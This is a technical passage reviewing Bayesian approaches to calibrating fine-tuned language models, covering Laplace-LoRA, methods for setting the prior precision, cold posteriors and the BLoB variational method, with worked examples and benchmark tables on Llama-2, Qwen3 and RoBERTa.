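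Yang and colleagues treat A and B as two separate linear layers. At rank 8, each layer has one 8 × 8 factor and one 4,096 × 4,096 factor. KFAC drops all covariance between layers, so it drops the covariance between A and B, even though the network uses only their product.

To avoid storing the large factors in full, Laplace-LoRA builds a compressed version of each one as it goes through the training data:

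1. Start with a matrix C of zeros, with 4,096 rows and 10 columns.
2. For each new example, add its vector to C as an eleventh column. The vector is the input a for layer A and the gradient g for layer B.
3. Compute a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the columns are strongest. Keep the ten strongest, each multiplied by its strength, as the new C.

The final CCᵀ approximates the large factor, and no step needs a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. For the query and value matrices in 32 layers, the factors at rank 8 take about 21 MB instead of 8.6 GB.

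The next step adds λI, which doesn't fit the Kronecker form. One shortcut adds part of the prior to each factor separately, but *A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models* warns that this makes the posterior artificially narrow. The low-rank form makes the shortcut unnecessary. Write the small factor as KKᵀ and let U = K ⊗ C. The covariance is then

Σ = (1/λ) I − (1/λ²) U M⁻¹ Uᵀ, with M = I + (1/λ) UᵀU

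The only matrix to invert is M, which has 80 rows and 80 columns when r is 8 and C has ten columns.

The first term of Σ is the prior variance, and the second subtracts variance in directions that the training data constrain. U has 80 columns, while A has 32,768 weights, so the posterior is as wide as the prior in at least 32,688 dimensions. Even without compression, most directions would stay unconstrained, because the exact F for 640 two-choice questions has a rank of at most 640, while the adapter has millions of weights. The width of a Laplace posterior therefore depends heavily on λ, which Yang and colleagues can choose using only the training data.

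### Predicting with a linearized network

The obvious way to use the posterior is to draw adapters from it and run the network with each one. Yang and colleagues instead replace the network by its first-order expansion around the trained weights:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ̂) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

Here f is the vector of logits for the answer options, and J is a matrix of derivatives with one row per option and one column per adapter weight. Since this is linear in θ, a Gaussian over weights gives a Gaussian over logits:

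f(x) ~ N( f(x, θ̂), Λ ), with Λ = J Σ Jᵀ

For a question with four options, Λ is a 4 × 4 matrix. To sample the logits, we factor Λ as RRᵀ, draw a vector ξ of standard Gaussian noise, and compute f(x, θ̂) + Rξ. We then convert each sample to probabilities and average the probabilities. Once J is available, further samples need no more passes through the network.

Earlier work had often found that linearized predictions beat those from sampled weights. One reason is that, for a classifier, F is the exact curvature of the linearized network's loss at θ̂, so the Gaussian suits that network better than the original. A second reason is specific to adapters. Changing B by dB and A by dA changes their product by B·dA + dB·A + dB·dA, and linearization drops the last term, which grows with the square of the posterior's spread. When thousands of directions keep their full prior variance, that term could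 outweigh what the adapter has learned.

The variance of a prediction also depends on the question. If the score for a new question depends on the weights in the same way as the scores for the training questions did, its row of J lies mostly in the constrained directions and the variance is small. If it depends on other directions, the variance is larger, as it was for x = 5 in the one-weight example, where the score changes five times as fast with w.

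### Joint sampling and its shortcuts

Yang and colleagues compared joint sampling from Λ, as above, with three other ways of turning the Gaussian over logits into probabilities, using Llama-2-7B on six tasks. Joint sampling consistently had the highest accuracy and was among the best on NLL. Sampling each logit independently and the generalized probit approximation were sometimes worse. The Laplace bridge, which uses a formula to convert the Gaussian into a distribution over probabilities, was often the worst. They attribute these results to the three alternatives using only the variances of the logits and ignoring the covariances.

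Covariances between logits matter because a change in the adapter often moves all the logits up or down together, which has no effect on the probabilities. Suppose two options have logits of 2 and 0, each with a variance of 9, and a covariance of 8.1. The gap between them has a variance of only 9 + 9 − 2 × 8.1 = 1.8. The point estimate gives the first option a probability of 0.88, and sampling the logits jointly lowers that to about 0.82. Sampling them independently ignores the covariance, which raises the variance of the gap to 18 and lowers the probability to 0.67, far too low.

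The generalized probit approximation divides each logit by its own factor, √(1 + πΛᵢᵢ/8), and gives 0.72 in this case. It can also change which option ranks first. Logits of 3 and 2 with variances of 9 and 1 become 1.41 and 1.69, which puts the second option ahead. Adding the same constant to both logits also changes the result, although it shouldn't. The one-weight example avoided these problems because it had a single score, whose variance was the right one to use.

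The Laplace bridge has a different problem on two-choice questions. If both logits have the same variance, the variance cancels out of the average probability, which stays at 0.88, as overconfident as the point estimate. This may partly explain why the bridge did so badly.

### Results without validation data

In their main test, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six sets of multiple-choice or true/false questions and held out no questions for tuning. Most calibration methods that need less compute, such as temperature scaling, require held-out questions. The table gives the ECE in percent, followed by the NLL, after 5,000 training steps of four questions each.

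| Task (training questions) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small (640) | 31.2 / 3.15 | 22.8 / 0.98 | 11.6 / 0.64 | 2.1 / 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge (1,119) | 31.0 / 3.28 | 18.2 / 1.21 | 18.3 / 1.00 | 7.4 / 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy (2,251) | 13.4 / 1.26 | 11.6 / 0.87 | 16.6 / 0.57 | 5.4 / 0.49 |
| Winogrande-medium (2,558) | 23.0 / 1.51 | 22.6 / 1.45 | 6.6 / 0.55 | 7.4 / 0.63 |
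| OpenBookQA (4,957) | 16.1 / 0.99 | 15.8 / 0.97 | 17.2 / 0.69 | 6.4 / 0.65 |
| BoolQ (9,427) | 4.0 / 0.35 | 4.0 / 0.35 | 17.0 / 0.44 | 2.1 / 0.34 |

On Winogrande-small, the ordinary model was 67.4% accurate and had an ECE of 31.2%, which implies an average confidence of nearly 99%. The KFAC version cut the ECE to 2.1%, with an accuracy of 67.3%. Its accuracy also stayed within a percentage point of the ordinary model's on the other tasks. Calibration improved only slightly on BoolQ, since the ordinary model was trained for only about two passes over that set and was already fairly well calibrated.

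Yang and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and usually found considerable gains from Laplace throughout training. Results from 5,000 steps alone might have favoured Laplace, because the ordinary model had by then gone through Winogrande-small about 31 times. The gain was still large at the checkpoint with the best test accuracy, which is a better stopping point than anyone could choose in practice.

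Most of the drop in NLL from 3.15 to 0.60 came from removing overconfidence on all questions, and little came from telling easy questions from hard ones. A model that is right 67.3% of the time and assigns 67.3% confidence to its answer on every two-choice question has an NLL of 0.63. On Winogrande-medium, the same constant-confidence rule would give 0.58, which is better than the KFAC version's 0.63. The rule is a useful baseline, but it isn't a fair competitor to a method with no validation data because it requires knowing the accuracy.

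The last-layer version helped on the two smallest sets and on ARC-Easy but made almost no difference on the other three. Yang and colleagues traced this to the source of the spread in the logits, which in the all-layer version came almost entirely from adapters below the output layer. The last-layer version had far less spread in total. Tuning λ on held-out questions widened that spread, and the last-layer version then did reasonably well.

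The Laplace approximation doesn't need to include every layer. Using 24 layers gave a slightly or clearly lower ECE than using all of them on five of the six tasks, and using only eight gave an ECE of 3.6% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 7.4% for all layers. Yang and colleagues saw no conclusive trend, except that using more than eight layers usually improved the NLL.

The diagonal version gave inconsistent results. It beat KFAC on Winogrande-medium, but it raised the ECE on BoolQ from 4.0% to 17.0% and lost about three points of accuracy on ARC-Challenge and two on ARC-Easy. *Laplace Redux* (2021), the paper behind the software package, reports that MacKay had advised against the diagonal form long before, and also cites later work that found it usable in deep enough networks. These results support MacKay's advice more than the later work, at least when λ is set from the training data. The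 diagonal version did much better when λ was tuned on held-out questions.

Results on other models were less uniform. On RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model from 2019, the KFAC version lowered the ECE on all six text-classification tasks, but either dropout or an average of recent checkpoints had a lower ECE on five of them. On Mistral-7B, the KFAC version had the best or equal-best NLL on every task, but the ECE rose from 16.1% to 21.8% on ARC-Challenge and from 8.5% to 21.6% on ARC-Easy. The same problem was worse in later tests with stronger models.

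### When the trained weights are not at a maximum

The derivation dropped the slope g on the assumption that θ̂ maximizes the posterior. Yang and colleagues call their starting point the posterior maximum, but they fine-tuned without weight decay, the penalty on large weights that corresponds to the prior, so they were maximizing only the likelihood. They also stopped training after a fixed number of steps, so the weights may not have reached the likelihood's maximum either.

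In the one-weight example, the best w without the prior is 1.39 instead of 0.90. A Gaussian centred there has a variance of 0.38, and the averaged prediction at x = 5 is 0.96 instead of 0.90. Keeping the slope term would mostly correct the error. The slope at 1.39 is −1.39, and multiplying it by the variance gives a shift that moves the centre to about 0.85. For an adapter, the simplest remedy is to fine-tune with a weight decay that matches λ, but λ is usually chosen after training.

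The wrong centre does have the advantage of barely changing accuracy, because the linearized prediction is centred on the logits of the ordinary fine-tuned model. Anyone who has tested that model therefore knows roughly what accuracy to expect, which would no longer be guaranteed if the centre were moved.

### Other adapters that fit the data

*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes Laplace-LoRA as a local Gaussian around one fine-tuned adapter. Another training run might reach a quite different adapter that fits the training data equally well, but the Gaussian gives such an adapter almost no probability.

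These alternatives matter only if they answer new questions differently, and some do not. For example, rotating the eight numbers that A passes to B, and undoing the rotation in B, leaves BA and the size of the weights unchanged. Infinitely many adapters related in this way have equal posterior probability and make the same predictions.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that missing distant solutions was not the main problem on their tasks. They also averaged three adapters from separate training runs, which should capture some of the disagreement between such solutions. On Winogrande-small, this reduced the ECE only from 31.2% to 24.7%, while Laplace around a single adapter reached 2.1%. However, three runs is a small number, and each adapter was overconfident on its own. The comparison also doesn't show whether the Laplace approximation is more uncertain on the questions the model is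 more likely to get wrong, which matters more for deciding which answers to send to a person.

### When there are few examples or very confident ones

*Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) cites a standard result that the relative error of a Laplace approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The paper argues that the method is therefore accurate in deep learning, where n is usually very large. This gives little assurance for fine-tuning, because the result relies on regularity conditions that suit a fixed number of weights and a growing dataset. The adapter for Llama-2-7B has about 9,000 weights for every question in Winogrande-small.

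Samplawski and colleagues found signs that Laplace does poorly with very small training sets. In their active-learning test, a model starts with ten labelled questions about which formula matches a plotted curve, then repeatedly picks ten more to have labelled. Laplace was the only Bayesian method that did not have a better NLL than the point estimates. They suspect that so few examples gave a poor estimate of the curvature.

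Their Winogrande results are more favourable to Laplace, which lowered the NLL in all 20 combinations of five Qwen3 models and four training-set sizes. For the model with eight billion weights, the NLL fell from 3.030 to 0.652 with 160 training questions and from 0.362 to 0.338 with 10,234. Laplace also beat a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy on the two larger training sets, but not on the two smaller ones, where the constant would have had an NLL of 0.600 against Laplace's 0.652 for 160 questions and 0.551 against 0.605 for 640.

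On ARC-Challenge, the method got worse as the model got better. The table shows ordinary fine-tuning first and Laplace second in each column.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 60.1 → 58.3 | 36.3 → 5.7 | 3.964 → 1.034 |
| 1.7 billion | 78.0 → 77.1 | 20.0 → 18.3 | 1.973 → 0.737 |
| 4 billion | 88.7 → 85.5 | 10.0 → 31.9 | 1.002 → 0.717 |
| 8 billion | 91.2 → 87.9 | 7.9 → 42.9 | 0.833 → 0.853 |
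| 14 billion | 93.5 → 90.1 | 5.7 → 45.7 | 0.544 → 0.851 |

With Laplace, the largest model became severely underconfident. It was right 90% of the time, but its average confidence must have been only about 44%. On ARC-Easy, the same model's ECE rose from 1.7% to 40.8%.

A plausible cause is that the loss has little curvature where answers are confident. In the one-weight example, if all ten trials succeed and λ is lowered to 0.01, the mode moves to w = 5.2, where the probability of success is 0.995. The loss is nearly flat there, so the curvature is only 0.06 and the variance is 16. The Gaussian puts about 10% of its probability on negative values of w, which make success less likely than failure. The true posterior puts almost none there, since even w = 0 would give ten straight successes a probability of only 1 in 1,024. At x = 1, the average probability of success is 0.99 under the true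 posterior but 0.87 under the Laplace approximation.

The quadratic expansion captures only the flat region around the trained weights, not the steep rise in loss beyond it. A strong model trained about 18 times on 1,119 mostly easy questions has much the same problem. The OpenBookQA results fit this explanation. The eight-billion-weight model was about as accurate there but had been trained on each of the 4,957 questions only about four times. Its ECE rose only from 5.6% to 7.1%, and its NLL improved from 0.350 to 0.245. A poor choice of λ could also have contributed, because the posterior's width depends more on the prior when the loss is flatter. If a Laplace model's average confidence on held-out questions is far below its accuracy, a larger λ is the first thing to try.

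## Setting the prior precision

A small fine-tuning set leaves a Laplace posterior with its prior variance, 1/λ, in most directions, so the choice of λ largely determines how uncertain the predictions are. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) found that the variance of the logits was inversely proportional to λ, to within 10%, for values of λ up to 30 times apart.

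Suppose the gap between two logits is 4, so that the point estimate gives the favoured answer a probability of 0.982, and the variance of the gap is 1,000/λ. The probit approximation then gives these averaged predictions:

| λ | Variance of the gap | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.982 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.858 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.550 |

A very large λ collapses the posterior to the point estimate, while a very small one brings the prediction close to chance. Neither problem shows up in accuracy on two-choice questions, because widening the Gaussian over the difference between the two logits doesn't change which answer is more probable. With three or more options, the ranking can change because some logits have more variance than others.

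### Marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood, or evidence, is the probability of the training answers averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. A prior that is too narrow excludes the weights that fit the data, while one that is too wide spends most of its probability on weights that fit badly. The Laplace approximation gives a formula for it:

log p(D | λ) ≈ log p(D | θ̂) − (λ/2) ‖θ̂‖² − ½ Σᵢ log(1 + fᵢ/λ)

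Here fᵢ is the curvature of the loss in direction i (an eigenvalue of F). The term log p(D | θ̂) measures fit, and the other two penalize complexity. The penalty on ‖θ̂‖² grows when the trained weights are large relative to the prior's width. The sum of logarithms grows when the posterior is much narrower than the prior.

Since θ̂ is already fixed when Laplace-LoRA chooses λ, the fit term doesn't change, and only the two penalties matter. Setting the slope to zero gives

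λ = γ / ‖θ̂‖², with γ = Σᵢ fᵢ / (fᵢ + λ)

A direction adds almost 1 to γ if the data determine it well and almost 0 if they don't, so γ roughly counts the well-determined directions. The formula uses only the training set, so no questions have to be held out. Yang and colleagues chose λ this way for their main results with Llama-2-7B.

Setting the prior precision by marginal likelihood worked badly when Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tried it on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. With 64 examples of customer reviews, the model was right 92% of the time but had an ECE of 0.390, so its average confidence was about 53%. On AG News, a four-topic news dataset, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 39.8%, and the NLL was 1.336, close to the 1.386 of a uniform guess.

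This may follow from the equation for λ. When a model answers its training questions with near certainty, the log-likelihood has little curvature, which makes γ small, and training without weight decay lets ‖θ̂‖² grow. Both lower λ. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues point out that the formula is valid only if θ̂ maximizes the posterior, which it doesn't after training without a prior. When they fine-tuned under a suitable prior, maximizing the marginal likelihood gave a λ close to that prior's precision, and calibration was good.

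The same failure may have contributed to the severe underconfidence of the larger Qwen3 models on ARC. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original implementation without tuning them for the new models.

### Validation search

Validation search picks the λ with the lowest NLL on held-out questions. It doesn't require θ̂ to be at a maximum, because it measures prediction quality directly. The usual version tries a grid of values, and each value needs new predictions for the whole validation set. Yang and colleagues thought a fine grid would take too much compute, so they used gradient descent on λ instead.

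They set aside 20% of each training set for this. The NLL was lower than with marginal likelihood on four of the six tasks (0.41 against 0.49 on ARC-Easy, for example) and the same on BoolQ. It was higher only on Winogrande-small, the smallest set (0.66 against 0.60), where the ECE was also higher (7.8% against 2.1%). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the prior precision was set, because the runs with validation data also used it to decide when to stop training.

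Holding out questions for validation does the most harm when data is scarce. With 64 examples, a 20% split leaves 51 for training and 13 for validation. A model that is right 88% of the time will answer all 13 correctly about one time in five. When that happens, the validation set doesn't penalize overconfidence, and the largest λ looks best.

### Prior predictive matching

Marginal likelihood and validation search both need a fine-tuned model. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues instead estimate λ before fine-tuning, from the pretrained model's errors on the training set. In their method, prior predictive matching, they search for a prior such that adapters drawn at random from it would change the model's predictions by about as much as is needed to match the training answers.

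Each entry of BA is a sum of r products, one for each unit of rank. Under the prior, both factors in a product have variance σ² = 1/λ, so the product has variance σ⁴ and the entry has variance

v = rσ⁴

(The paper writes this as θ = Kσ⁴, but θ already stands for the weights here.) If the software multiplies BA by α/r, the variance becomes α²σ⁴/r. An estimate of v then gives the prior precision:

λ = α / √(vr)

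To estimate v, take a yes/no task and let eₙ be the label of example n (1 or 0) minus the pretrained model's probability of a 1. A single residual can't separate the change that the task needs from the randomness of the label. Residuals on different examples can, because one adapter has to serve the whole task. If the pretrained model rates two similar film reviews too low, the same update would correct both, so their residuals tend to have the same sign. The randomness of the labels is independent across examples and averages out. To a first approximation,

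E[eₙeₘ] ≈ v ⟨gₙ, gₘ⟩ for n ≠ m

where gₙ is the gradient of the pretrained model's probability with respect to the adapted matrices, and ⟨gₙ, gₘ⟩ is large when the same update moves both predictions. Fitting v by least squares over all pairs gives

v̂ = Σₙ≠ₘ eₙeₘ ⟨gₙ, gₘ⟩ / Σₙ≠ₘ ⟨gₙ, gₘ⟩²

The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass over the training set. It doesn't need to list the pairs because both sums can be rewritten as sums over single examples. Random projections reduce the dimension of the gradients. If v̂ is zero or negative, the method sets λ to its maximum, which amounts to using the point estimate.

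In simulations with a known prior, the average estimate of σ was within 6% of the truth for classification. However, each simulated classification task had 400,000 examples, far more than a typical fine-tuning set. The approximation also assumes small changes, and is accurate while the prior variance of the output probability is below about 0.003, a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. For larger changes, the method tends to choose too large a λ, which leaves the model overconfident.

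### Results on RoBERTa-large

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested the method on AG News and three sets of reviews to classify as positive or negative, with 64 to 4,096 examples and three random seeds. Two runs are missing, which leaves 46. Every method used the same fine-tuned adapters and the same KFAC curvature, so only λ differed. They held out 20% of the examples in every case. This is the NLL averaged over the four tasks:

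| Method | 64 examples | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Prior predictive matching | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Validation search | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Prior predictive matching + temperature | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Point estimate + temperature | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

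Prior predictive matching had a lower NLL than the point estimate in all 46 runs, with essentially the same accuracy. It also beat marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples, but with 4,096 examples, marginal likelihood was better on two of the four tasks. Estimating the prior precision this way took at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning.

The point estimate was a weak baseline because it was trained for 10,000 steps of 32 examples, which is about 6,300 passes over a training set of 51 examples and nearly 100 passes over the largest sets. Validation search still achieved an NLL 0.03 to 0.09 nats lower than prior predictive matching. Adding a temperature fitted on the validation set reduced that gap to at most 0.01 nats with 256 or more examples, but adding a temperature to the plain point estimate worked about as well. On these tasks, 50 held-out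 examples would therefore have been enough to get nearly all of the improvement in NLL without a distribution over weights.

With only 13 held-out examples, the temperature was unreliable. It raised the average NLL of prior predictive matching from 0.40 to 0.52, mostly because the NLL doubled on one set of film reviews. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues write that it harmed every method at this size, but in their own per-task results it lowered the point estimate's average NLL from 0.81 to 0.63.

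Setting λ before training also allows fine-tuning with the matching weight decay, so that the Laplace approximation is centred on the posterior mode for that prior. This improved calibration and made the choice of λ after training much less important. It slightly reduced accuracy on the smallest training sets, where the prior kept the adapted model close to the pretrained one.

### Changing the rank

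The formula λ = α/√(vr) also implies that λ should fall in proportion to 1/√r if α stays the same, because the task determines v. Increasing the rank r from 8 to 32 should halve λ.

In practice, the best λ fell about twice as fast. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues fine-tuned on AG News and the customer reviews at ranks from 4 to 64 and searched for the λ with the lowest validation NLL. From rank 8 to rank 32, the best λ fell to a quarter of its value on AG News (from 1,585 to 398) and to about a sixth on the reviews (from 398 to 63). Over all the runs, it was nearly proportional to r^(−1).

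They attribute the difference to linearized prediction, which drops the term dB·dA from the change in BA and keeps B·dA and dB·A. The prior is centred on B = A = 0, where only dB·dA remains. With the α/r multiplier, the variance of that term is proportional to 1/(rλ²), and keeping it constant gives the rule λ ∝ r^(−1/2). If the trained weights are about the same size at every rank, the variance of B·dA and dB·A is proportional to 1/(rλ), and keeping it constant requires λ to fall as 1/r.

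With linearized predictions, dividing λ by four therefore makes sense when the rank goes from 8 to 32, followed by a check on held-out data. Under the r^(−1/2) rule, the NLL on AG News rose from 0.380 at rank 8 to 0.448 at rank 32, while the best λ gave about 0.305 at both ranks. Fitting a temperature removed this degradation. For predictions from sampled adapters, which keep all three terms, the best λ should fall at a rate between the two rules, but the paper doesn't test this.

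### Giving the prior less weight

Variational methods have a second setting that affects the width of the posterior. They choose a distribution q by maximizing

E_q[log p(D | θ)] − β KL(q ‖ p)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p), measures how far the approximate posterior q is from the prior p. *BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) re-weights the KL term to trade off fitting the data against approximating the posterior. Samplawski and colleagues also weight the term by a factor β, where β = 1 corresponds to Bayes' rule.

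Dividing the expression by β doesn't change which q is best, so setting β to 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying the log-likelihood by ten. This counts each of 640 training questions ten times, which departs from Bayes' rule because each was observed only once. For a single weight, the posterior variance falls from 1/(λ + Nh) to 1/(λ + 10Nh). Lowering β therefore narrows the posterior, while lowering λ widens it.

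A small β helps in practice because the KL term adds up a contribution from every random weight, and an adapter has thousands of weights per training question. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) describes the resulting "prior dominance", in which the best factorized Gaussian for a very wide network returns to the prior regardless of the data. The paper studies linear networks with one hidden layer of width M and shrinks β as M grows. Making β proportional to 1/√M could restore the correct average prediction, and 1/M could restore the correct variance, but no schedule of this kind restored both. Like these networks, an adapter is a product of two matrices, but its rank, which corresponds to M, is usually small, so these limits may not describe it well.

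Giving the likelihood more weight in this way is called tempering. A cold posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, with T below 1. For a Gaussian posterior, this leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by T.

*Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) objects that tempering does not target the true posterior and makes models harder to compare. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that tempered posteriors are exact Bayesian posteriors for a different likelihood and prior. This makes tempering easier to defend, but tuning β on held-out data still means choosing the model by its performance on that data, as in validation search.

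### Why cold posteriors often predict better

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks predicted better with a posterior temperature T below 1, and that at T = 1 they did worse than ordinary training. This "cold posterior effect" was surprising because exact Bayesian averaging should give the best predictions if the model is right. Researchers have since looked for the cause in the data, the model and the approximation.

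One explanation for the cold posterior effect is that people curate the data. If a dataset keeps only images whose labellers all agreed, each label carries the evidence of several. With three independent labellers, the likelihood should be cubed, which is the same as tempering it with T = 1/3. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) supports this experimentally: adding noise to the labels made the effect disappear and eventually reverse.

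Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, could also be responsible for the cold posterior effect. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) found that cold posteriors weren't needed for near-optimal performance and that the effect was largely an artifact of augmentation. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) reports that tempering the likelihood is enough to correct the mismatch augmentation creates. But *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* notes that accounting for augmentation doesn't entirely remove the effect in some models.

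Others attribute the cold posterior effect to the prior. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020) shows that common priors over weights can imply very noisy labels, and that tempering usually reduces this assumed noise. According to the *Primer*, priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian also weaken the effect, which was still not fully explained in 2023.

The approximation can produce the effect even if the data and the model are fine. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear regression. In the earlier example of two correlated weights, the correct standard deviation was 0.1 in one direction and 1 in the other, while the diagonal Gaussian had 0.14 in both. The training data must have varied mostly along the well-determined direction, so for similar inputs the diagonal Gaussian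 has about twice the correct variance, and T = 0.5 corrects it. For inputs along the other direction, the variance is already 50 times too small, and T = 0.5 makes it 100 times too small. A temperature chosen on familiar questions can therefore make a model more overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

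## Learning the spread during fine-tuning with variational methods

Variational inference learns the centre and spread of the distribution over weights together during fine-tuning. Unlike a Laplace approximation, which estimates the spread from the curvature at the centre, it evaluates the loss across the distribution, so it can detect steep rises in the loss that don't show up in that curvature.

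### The variational objective

The method starts from a simple family of distributions q, usually Gaussians with a separate mean and standard deviation for every weight. The aim is to find the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior. Nobody can compute that divergence directly, because it contains the unknown constant p(D), but an identity gets around the problem:

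log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p(θ)) + KL(q ‖ p(θ | D))

The left-hand side doesn't depend on q, so raising the sum of the first two terms on the right lowers the last term, the divergence from the posterior, by the same amount. Training therefore maximizes that sum, which is the expected log-likelihood minus the divergence from the prior, or the earlier objective with β = 1. Both parts are computable, the first by drawing weights from q.

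Maximizing this requires gradients for the standard deviations, which affect the loss only through random draws. The reparameterization trick writes each draw as

w = μ + σε

where ε comes from a standard Gaussian that never changes. Once ε is drawn, μ and σ are ordinary parameters. If the loss has slope g at the drawn weight, the gradient is g for μ and gε for σ. Suppose a draw with ε = 2 lands where the loss is rising with a slope of 3. The gradient for σ is then 6, and the update narrows the distribution. On a straight slope, draws on either side of the mean cancel out, so only curvature narrows it.

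The divergence from the prior pushes the other way. For a weight with mean M and standard deviation Ω, under a Gaussian prior centred on zero with standard deviation σ_p, it is, up to a constant,

(M² + Ω²) / (2σ_p²) − log Ω

If the training data don't constrain the weight, only this penalty acts on it. The penalty's slope in Ω is Ω/σ_p² − 1/Ω, which is zero at Ω = σ_p, and the best M is zero, so the weight's distribution returns to the prior. If the data add an average curvature of h for each of N examples, the best variance is 1/(λ + Nh), with λ = 1/σ_p². This is the Laplace formula, except that h is averaged over q instead of evaluated at a single point.

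The difference is large in the earlier one-weight example, where all ten trials succeeded and λ was 0.01. The Laplace approximation put about 10% of its probability on negative weights and gave success a probability of 0.87 instead of 0.99. The best variational Gaussian has a similar standard deviation, 3.7 against 4, but its centre is at about 9.7 instead of 5.2, farther from the region where the loss rises steeply. It therefore puts less than 0.5% of its probability on negative weights and gives the correct 0.99. It is still too narrow, since the true posterior has a standard deviation of about 5.7.

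### BLoB: a random A and a fixed B

BLoB, short for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation, gives every entry of A its own mean and standard deviation and keeps B as a point estimate. Wang and colleagues chose this because LoRA training starts with B at zero. If B were random too, BA would average zero at the start, but each training step uses only one draw, so every adapted layer would be noisy from the first step. With a point estimate, B starts at exactly zero, so the noise in A has no effect until training changes B.

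Leaving B fixed also halves the memory for the standard deviations when a layer has as many inputs as outputs. And it makes the full matrix W₀ + BA exactly Gaussian, which it would not be if B and A were both random. Entries in the same column are correlated through B, and different columns are independent.

Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence for the full matrix equals the divergence for A alone if the prior on each of the full matrix's columns has covariance σ_p²BBᵀ. Training therefore never has to handle the full matrix. Awkwardly, the prior on the full matrix changes whenever B does, whereas a prior in the usual sense is fixed before training.

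The standard deviations in BLoB also need to grow quickly, because they start at 0.0025 or less and a typical run has only 5,000 steps. The usual way to keep a standard deviation Ω positive is to write it as log(1 + e^ρ) and train ρ. When Ω is small, a step with learning rate η multiplies it by about 1 + η. If we write Ω = G² and train G instead, each step adds about 4η to Ω, however small Ω is. With η = 0.0001, growing from 0.01 to nearly 1 takes about 46,000 steps with the usual form and 2,500 with the square, ignoring the slowdown near the end. In Wang and colleagues' simulation of the penalty alone, convergence took nearly 100,000 steps with the usual form and about 5,000 with the square.

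Another addition, flipout, reduces the noise in the gradients. Normally all the questions in a batch share one draw of the weights, so an unlucky draw affects all of them. Flipout multiplies the shared noise by a different pattern of random signs for each question. Changing signs doesn't alter the distribution of Gaussian noise centred on zero, so every question still gets a valid draw, and the draws are close to independent.

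The weight on the divergence doubles from one batch to the next, so training mostly fits the data in early batches and applies nearly all of the penalty in the last few. Wang and colleagues also adjust the length of this schedule with a formula that treats 640 training questions as about 1,260 and 9,427 as about 3,640. These practical fixes have no basis in Bayes' rule, but simpler versions can fail. Bayes by Backprop, a 2015 method that lacks them, reached only 56.5% accuracy on Winogrande-small with Llama-2-7B, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points between runs.

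### What BLoB achieved on Llama-2-7B

Wang and colleagues used the same six tasks as the Laplace-LoRA paper and trained for 5,000 steps, with four questions per step. Each cell gives accuracy and ECE in percent, then NLL. The fourth column is for a model with its weights set to their learned means, and the last is for predictions averaged over ten draws of the weights.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Laplace | BLoB, mean only | BLoB, ten draws |
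|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 69.0 / 29.8 / 3.17 | 69.2 / 4.2 / 0.60 | 70.9 / 20.6 / 0.91 | 69.1 / 9.4 / 0.63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 69.1 / 29.0 / 2.85 | 66.8 / 16.3 / 1.03 | 70.8 / 20.6 / 1.19 | 68.8 / 9.6 / 0.78 |
| ARC-Easy | 85.7 / 13.1 / 1.17 | 80.1 / 33.3 / 0.88 | 86.7 / 9.4 / 0.56 | 85.6 / 3.6 / 0.40 |
| Winogrande-medium | 74.5 / 20.6 / 0.95 | 75.6 / 7.4 / 0.57 | 74.6 / 11.2 / 0.60 | 73.7 / 3.0 / 0.54 |
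| OpenBookQA | 81.5 / 12.6 / 0.73 | 82.1 / 8.7 / 0.52 | 82.7 / 8.4 / 0.56 | 81.5 / 3.8 / 0.50 |
| BoolQ | 86.5 / 3.2 / 0.32 | 87.0 / 1.3 / 0.31 | 86.8 / 2.5 / 0.32 | 87.0 / 1.4 / 0.31 |

With ten draws, BLoB had a lower NLL than ordinary fine-tuning on every task, at about the same accuracy. It also beat Laplace on four tasks and tied on BoolQ. The Laplace results come from a reimplementation that did badly on ARC-Easy, where Yang and colleagues had reported an ECE of 5.4% and an NLL of 0.49. BLoB still has a lower NLL than their original figures on every task except Winogrande-small, but the underlying fine-tuned models also differed.

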